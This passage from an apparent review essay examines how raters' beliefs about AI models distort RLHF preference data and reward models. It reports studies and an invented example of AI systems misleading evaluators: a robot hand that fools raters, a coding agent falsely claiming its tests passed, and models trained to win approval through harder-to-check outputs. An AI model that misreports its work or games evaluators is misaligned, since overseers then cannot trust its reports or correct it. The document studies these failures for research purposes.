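The researchers then trained a model to sound less human and showed people its answers beside the original model's. They used only prompts where the two models differed noticeably in tone. People preferred the less human-like answer for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, which isn't a significant difference.

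Some raters' comments express a belief about what models are. In one case, a user had asked how to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family, and the original model began by saying that it was very sorry. A rater objected to "the AI implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things". Few people would criticize a friend for saying the same thing, so the objection depends on believing that a model has no feelings and that its answer shouldn't suggest otherwise. Other raters, however, liked the original because it seemed friendlier and less robotic.

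The larger pattern has several other possible explanations. Raters who preferred the less human-like answers often said those answers were more to the point, which is a reason to prefer them whoever wrote them. Answers with a human tone also tended to be worse. In Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky's printed examples, one human-like answer is a request for clarification instead of help, and another is a reminiscence about Colorado in response to a question about legalizing weed. Answers that scored low for human-like tone also tended to be longer, and raters often reward length. The researchers compared the average scores of preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt, which can't separate the effect of tone from these other differences.

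Raters preferred less human-like text in all five collections, but their beliefs about models are an especially poor explanation for two of them. The prompts in Stanford Human Preferences aren't phrased as requests to a language model, and the feedback in UltraFeedback comes from AI. Something other than people's views of chatbots must therefore produce at least part of the pattern. The PRISM data also showed no significant difference between people who were familiar with language models and people who weren't. Familiarity is a poor measure of what somebody thinks a model is, but it would be a little surprising for it to make no difference if beliefs about models were the main cause.

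The comments show that a reviewer's view of language models can determine an individual rating. How often this happens is unknown, and the 4% gap isn't a good estimate of it.

### Ratings that may not reflect a preference

One objection is that many raters have no stable preference that a belief about the author could change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take this argument from survey researchers, who found decades ago that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. The same person may give an unrelated answer when asked again months later. The researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

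In the PRISM data, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which someone rated almost the same exchange twice. In 136 of them (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. They also examined 44 large differences between ratings of exactly the same prompt and answer, and classified 25 as non-attitudes.

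Some of these changes may be reasonable responses to the other answers on the screen. PRISM participants saw up to four models' answers to the same prompt and rated them all. A plain "Hi there!" might deserve 100 beside three broken replies but much less beside three better ones. Ghafouri and colleagues matched the prompt, the answer and the model, but don't mention matching the other answers participants saw.

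In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues' most quoted result, which uses these ratings, is that removing the less consistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Their appendix suggests a smaller number. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two.

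Their measure of consistency is also questionable. They called raters inconsistent if their ratings varied nearly as much within a theme, such as privacy, as across randomly chosen prompts. But Li and colleagues had deliberately written prompts at many levels of harm, so someone who judged each request by its danger and ignored its theme would count as inconsistent even if their opinions were stable. This might also explain why the "inconsistent" raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, since they may have recognized more of the mild requests as mild.

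A more direct test compared ratings of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. In 17% of the pairs of ratings, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The test used only three pairs of prompts, but settled opinions can't easily explain differences this large.

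If ratings are this unstable, the effects of raters' views will be harder to detect. Suppose the true correlation between raters' views of models and how much they reward a warm tone is 0.3. If noise makes up half of the variation in the ratings and two fifths of the variation in answers to a questionnaire about models, the expected correlation in the data is $0.3 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.6}$, or about 0.16. Researchers would need roughly 290 raters to have a good chance of detecting it, compared with about 85 if there were no noise. A small study that found no correlation would therefore be weak evidence that none exists.

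Views may still matter despite this objection. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from preferences that people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. One person rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A description of the model could influence a rater who is still forming an opinion more than one who has already decided.

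### Biases that many raters share

Collecting more ratings reduces random noise but doesn't remove a bias that many raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that working conditions may create such a bias, because raters who spend long periods reading distressing material may start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional support.

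If a fraction $f$ of ratings come from people in that state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by $\delta$, the overall preference for it rises by $f\delta$. With a fifth of ratings affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%. Adding more raters who are affected at the same rates doesn't reduce this bias. Raters who work for the same contractor and see the same material may also shift in the same direction, so measuring their agreement wouldn't reveal the problem.

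Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderators, and they have no direct evidence that strain has affected preference ratings. But the same reasoning about averaging applies to raters' beliefs about the model. If a company's guidelines told every rater to think of the model as a friendly colleague, any effect on their ratings would remain after averaging, while the effects of beliefs raters already held might partly cancel out.

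### Views and ratings in the same study

No study seems to ask raters what they think a language model is and then compare their answers with their preference ratings, though several come close. Chen and colleagues changed people's beliefs with their videos about machines, tools and companions, but measured trust and reliance. Li and colleagues asked their raters about their familiarity with AI, but combined the answers with empathy, imagination and moral concerns into a single factor, and their raters rated prompts. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), a general tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things had little or no correlation with how people perceived language models or how much they said they relied on them. That tendency covers much more than chatbots, so someone could score low on it and still think of ChatGPT as a colleague.

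*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) is the closest study of actual ratings. Before rating any answers, PRISM participants said how important it was to them that a model be factual, creative, safe and so on. The study compared these priorities with 29,347 ratings. People who cared more about a quality favored models that other participants saw as strong on it, but they didn't favor answers that scored higher on a text-based measure of that quality. Features the survey didn't ask about, such as length, formatting and the wording of refusals, were at least as closely related to the ratings.

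Asking raters whether a model is more like a tool or a colleague could run into the same difficulty, because the question is just as general. Concrete requests were more informative in the PRISM data. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, rewarded length less. Asking raters whether a chatbot should ever say sorry might therefore predict their ratings better than asking them what a chatbot is.

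## What mistaken beliefs do to models trained on human feedback

A developer who wrongly believes an agent's report ends up with one faulty change to a program. When a paid rater makes the same mistake, the rating becomes training data and teaches the model to write more such reports. The harm depends on how the model's developers use ratings in training and whether they know what the raters believed.

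### How ratings become a reward

In the Bradley-Terry model described earlier, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another is $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference between their values to that rater. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Developers see only the choices, so they have to work backwards to the values. They adjust a reward model until its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

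$$-\sum \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

over all the rated pairs. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), used people's pairwise comparisons to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments, which took a person less than an hour to make.

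The same project also produced an early case of training on a mistaken belief. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, and the raters approved because they thought it was grasping the object. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

### Rewarding what the rater thinks happened

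Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose another way to deal with such mistakes, which is to work out what the rater believed and interpret the rating accordingly. They assume that a rater cares about certain features of what the AI did, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. Three lists of numbers then describe the situation. The first, λ, is how strongly each feature was truly present. The second, ε, is how strongly the rater believes it was present. The third, R, is how much the rater values each feature. Multiplying strengths by values and adding up gives

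$$\text{true value} = \langle \lambda, R\rangle = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i, \qquad \text{feedback} = \langle \epsilon, R\rangle = \sum_i \epsilon_i R_i$$

For the robot hand, the true strength of "holding the ball" was 0, but the raters believed it was close to 1. Ordinary training credits their approval to what the robot did, so it rewards the robot for putting its hand in front of the ball. If developers knew that the raters thought the robot was holding the ball, they could credit the approval to holding it instead. The rating would then accurately reflect what people want, even though the raters were fooled.

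A rater's beliefs can be wrong because some evidence is hidden, as with the single camera angle, or because the rater sees everything but can't judge it, as with a long mathematical proof. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an earlier paper by Lang and colleagues, focused on hidden evidence. In one example, a person who sees an empty log has to guess whether the agent hid an error. The paper described beliefs as probabilities over everything that might have happened. Lang and Forré think it is more realistic to assume that people judge a few broad features.

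### Two raters and a false report

This invented example shows how a rater's view of language models could enter the training data. A coding agent couldn't run its tests but reports that they all passed. Two raters compare this report with an honest alternative, "I could not run them," and see only these closing messages. Both value passing tests at 10 and the honest admission at 5, and both fully believe the admission. One rater treats the agent as a reliable colleague and believes the false report with strength 0.9. The other treats it as a text predictor and believes the report with strength 0.3.

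| | Colleague view | Text-predictor view | Knows the tests never ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed strength of "the tests pass" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Value given to the false report | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Value given to the honest admission | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of preferring the false report | 0.98 | 0.12 | under 0.01 |

If the two raters each supply half of the ratings, the false report beats the honest admission in 55% of comparisons. A reward model trained on these ratings will score the false report about 0.2 higher than the honest admission, when the false report should score 5 lower.

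Training can turn this small lead into a large one, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also warn. Developers commonly maximize the reward r minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the original model. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β at 0.1, a model that at first wrote the two answers equally often would end up writing the false report 88% of the time.

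Testing the reward model on held-out ratings wouldn't expose the problem, because those ratings reflect the same beliefs. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a similar problem in real data, where reward models learned unstable labels with no visible change in the standard measures. The gap between 0.98 and 0.12 could point to the problem if anyone checked for it. But *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major papers on this kind of training, most of which didn't report how much their raters agreed.

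*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that, among people checking labels suggested by an AI, those who liked AI more were more likely to miss its errors. This makes such differences in belief plausible. But over half of the participants never answered the attitude survey, and liking AI isn't the same as thinking of it as a colleague.

Hiring only suspicious raters wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent did run the tests, they passed, and it sent the same message. The rater with the text-predictor view still believes it with strength 0.3, so prefers "I could not run them" 88% of the time, although the true report is worth twice as much. Raters who can't tell true reports from false ones can only teach the agent to claim success more or less often. To teach it to claim success only when the tests pass, they need sensitivity, which here means seeing the test log.

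### Working back to what the raters value

If developers knew both raters' beliefs, they could correct for them. The first rater's preference of 0.98 corresponds to a difference in value of 4. The honest admission is worth 5, so the false report must have been worth 9 to this rater. Dividing 9 by the rater's belief of 0.9 gives a value of 10 for passing tests. The second rater's preference of 0.12 corresponds to a difference of −2, so the report was worth 3, and 3 divided by 0.3 is also 10. Both raters valued passing tests equally and disagreed only about what had happened. Developers could then score the false report by what really happened, which gives it 0.

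They wouldn't even need to know in advance that the admission was worth 5. If $v$ is the value of passing tests and $h$ the value of the admission, the two raters give two equations:

$$0.9v - h = 4, \qquad 0.3v - h = -2$$

The only solution is $v = 10$ and $h = 5$. The raters' disagreement, which a pooled reward model treats as noise, therefore makes it possible to separate their beliefs from their values. This works only if the raters have the same values. Otherwise, a rater who strongly believes the report but cares little about tests can make the same choices as one who doubts the report but cares a lot about tests.

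Fairly rough estimates of belief are enough in this example. If developers assumed that everybody believed the report with strength 0.6, the pooled ratings would give passing tests a value of about 8.7, and the false report would still score 0.

Knowing that the tests never ran is much more important. But a developer who knows that could tell the raters, which would be easier than modeling their beliefs. Modeling their beliefs is more promising when telling them wouldn't help, such as when a security flaw is too subtle for them to understand.

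### When the values can't be recovered

Knowing the raters' beliefs is sometimes not enough to infer what they value. Lang and Forré give the example of a person who judges blocks of code by four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The person scores four blocks and notices no vulnerabilities, although one block contains one. Because the person believes the strength of "vulnerability" is 0 in every block, the scores would be the same whether they hated vulnerabilities or loved them, and a reward that favors vulnerable code fits the feedback perfectly.

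Lang and Forré call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity. It consists of all the differences in true value that would leave all the feedback unchanged. A belief model is a full description of the features, their true strengths and their believed strengths. It is complete if the ambiguity is zero, which is guaranteed if adding and subtracting multiples of the believed lists ε can reproduce the true list λ for everything the AI might do.

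In the code example, developers need only one more block, with a vulnerability the person notices but otherwise matching the block whose vulnerability the person missed. The difference between the two scores measures how much weight the person gives to vulnerabilities, and developers can use it to correct the score of the misjudged block. So raters don't have to catch every error, but as a group they must sometimes catch every kind of error that matters.

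This condition gives a company a reason to want raters with different views of language models. If every rater thought of the agent as autocomplete and never noticed when it loosened a test, their ratings would contain no information about how bad that is. A few raters who looked for shortcuts could supply that information. The benefit would be much smaller if the company pooled all the ratings without recording what each rater believed.

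No company can write down exactly which features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré don't require developers to know the rater's true belief model. They allow a substitute that "covers" it, meaning that for any values the rater might hold, the substitute can reproduce both the true scores and the resulting feedback. If the substitute is also complete, developers can use it to recover the right values, but it may have more ambiguity than the true model.

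They suggest building the substitute from a large AI model. The model's internal state when it reads the full record would represent what really happened. The internal state of a second version, adapted to understand only what a human would, would represent what the rater believed. Developers would use the ratings to fit a simple reward to the second version's internal state, then apply that reward to the first's. They could create the second version by telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using a copy from earlier in training with blind spots similar to the evaluator's.

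Lang and Forré present this as a preliminary idea and haven't tested it. A model can imitate what a person would say while internally representing an error the person missed, and the method would then assign the wrong beliefs. A "typical" evaluator also blends the colleague and text-predictor views. Finally, choices show only differences in value, so the recovered scores can be wrong unless the total feature strength is the same for every answer.

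*Users as Annotators* (2025) models raters more simply and closer to current practice. When a chatbot's users choose between answers from a stronger and a weaker model, attentive users should pick the stronger model's answer more often, while casual ones may choose at random. Each user's choices therefore give an estimate of how attentive they are. But this estimate wouldn't identify the rater with the colleague view, who may read carefully and still believe a false report.

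### Training a model to win approval

Training can also make raters' mistakes more frequent if it favors answers whose errors they tend to miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two small models, now long out of date. One answered questions about long stories, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained both on rewards meant to imitate human approval, then gave people three minutes per question and ten per program to judge whether the answers were correct.

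After training, evaluators approved more of the answers, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The evaluators' error rate rose in every experiment, from 31% to 46% for programs. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the increase wasn't due to less effort. But the programs had become harder to read, and incorrect ones more often passed the few simple tests that evaluators thought to write. The reward had encouraged this by counting a program as a success if it passed the two simplest tests.

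Researchers often cited the result as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). The training code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward model never received the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but not for being right. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. Accuracy stayed close to chance when they made the other changes but didn't provide the full stories.

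They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. In an online version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, they add that they would be somewhat surprised if cut-off text explained most of the effect on programs. In a reply included in the same post, the original researchers say that such cuts are common in practice and that withholding the story simulates the situation of people who have no time to check a long source.

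Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that the evaluators in the 2024 study made more mistakes, but they question whether ordinary training would have the same effect. The reward model that was never given the story is an extreme case of what Lang and Forré describe, because its score for an argument couldn't depend on whether the argument was true. Giving it the evidence seems to have made honesty the better strategy. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

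### Changing the raters instead

Developers could also try to make raters behave the way the training method assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple game. A vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned the scoring, then compared pairs of short paths.

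Raters can compare paths by different rules. One rule adds up the points each path earned. Another, called regret, measures how far each path's moves fell short of the best possible ones. A lottery winner does well by the first rule but badly by the second, because buying the ticket was still a poor decision. If the training method assumes one rule and raters follow the other, the method will learn the wrong values from sensible choices.

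The researchers tried three interventions. They displayed each path's points or regret beside it, taught people to calculate one of these, or changed only the question. They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for total points and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table shows whether people's choices moved toward the intended rule, compared with those of a control group.

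| Intervention | People per group | Toward total points | Toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the calculation | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then switch to a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear change |

Teaching had a strong effect within one game but carried over to a new game only for the easier rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. Rewording the question takes the least effort of the interventions and had the weakest effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage a third rule significantly moved people toward regret instead.

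Getting raters to follow a rule also didn't always improve training. Most of the interventions improved the learned rewards, including some that had no clear effect on people's choices. But when people learned to add up points and made their choices in the same game, the rewards learned from those choices performed worse than the control group's.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. The researchers could check the learned rewards against the game's known scoring system, but a letter of condolence has no known correct score. Most ratings of language models also concern a single answer, where the rules largely agree. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be more useful for models that work through many steps. They also note that a quantity such as total points may be hard to explain for a language model's output, which leaves rewording the question as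 the most practical option.

These interventions also address a different problem from the one in the false test report example. The two raters there already follow the same rule and hold the same values, but they disagree about whether the tests passed. Instructions about how to turn values into choices would not resolve that disagreement.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) changed what raters believed about the agent. Before rating a self-driving car, some people saw a video of it driving well, others saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, once quickly and once more cautiously. People who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious driving more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = .015, with 46 people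 in each of these two groups). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with very high confidence.

These raters could see everything the car did in each clip. Their beliefs mattered because a fast maneuver is a good example only for a car that can repeat it safely. In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent that moved randomly half the time. With ratings based on the assumption that it had perfect control, the agent learned to walk beside a cliff and scored −8.5 on average, compared with −7.4 when the ratings accounted for its random moves. But for an agent that moved randomly only 10% of the time, assuming perfect control worked better than using accurate beliefs.

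Dandekar and colleagues also prove that if a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in expected reward, where γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. This limit is loose, since it is 100δ when γ is 0.99. The simplest proof assumes noiseless ratings, and the result covers only agents that learn each situation separately, unlike language models.

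They recommend showing raters a representative sample of the agent's current behavior, and warn that a hand-picked sample would manipulate the raters. For a coding agent, the sample could be past reports, each marked with whether the tests had actually passed. But if 60% of those reports were true, both raters in the invented example might reasonably settle on a belief of 0.6, and would then prefer the false report 73% of the time. If they saw the log for the report they were rating, that rate would fall to under 1%.
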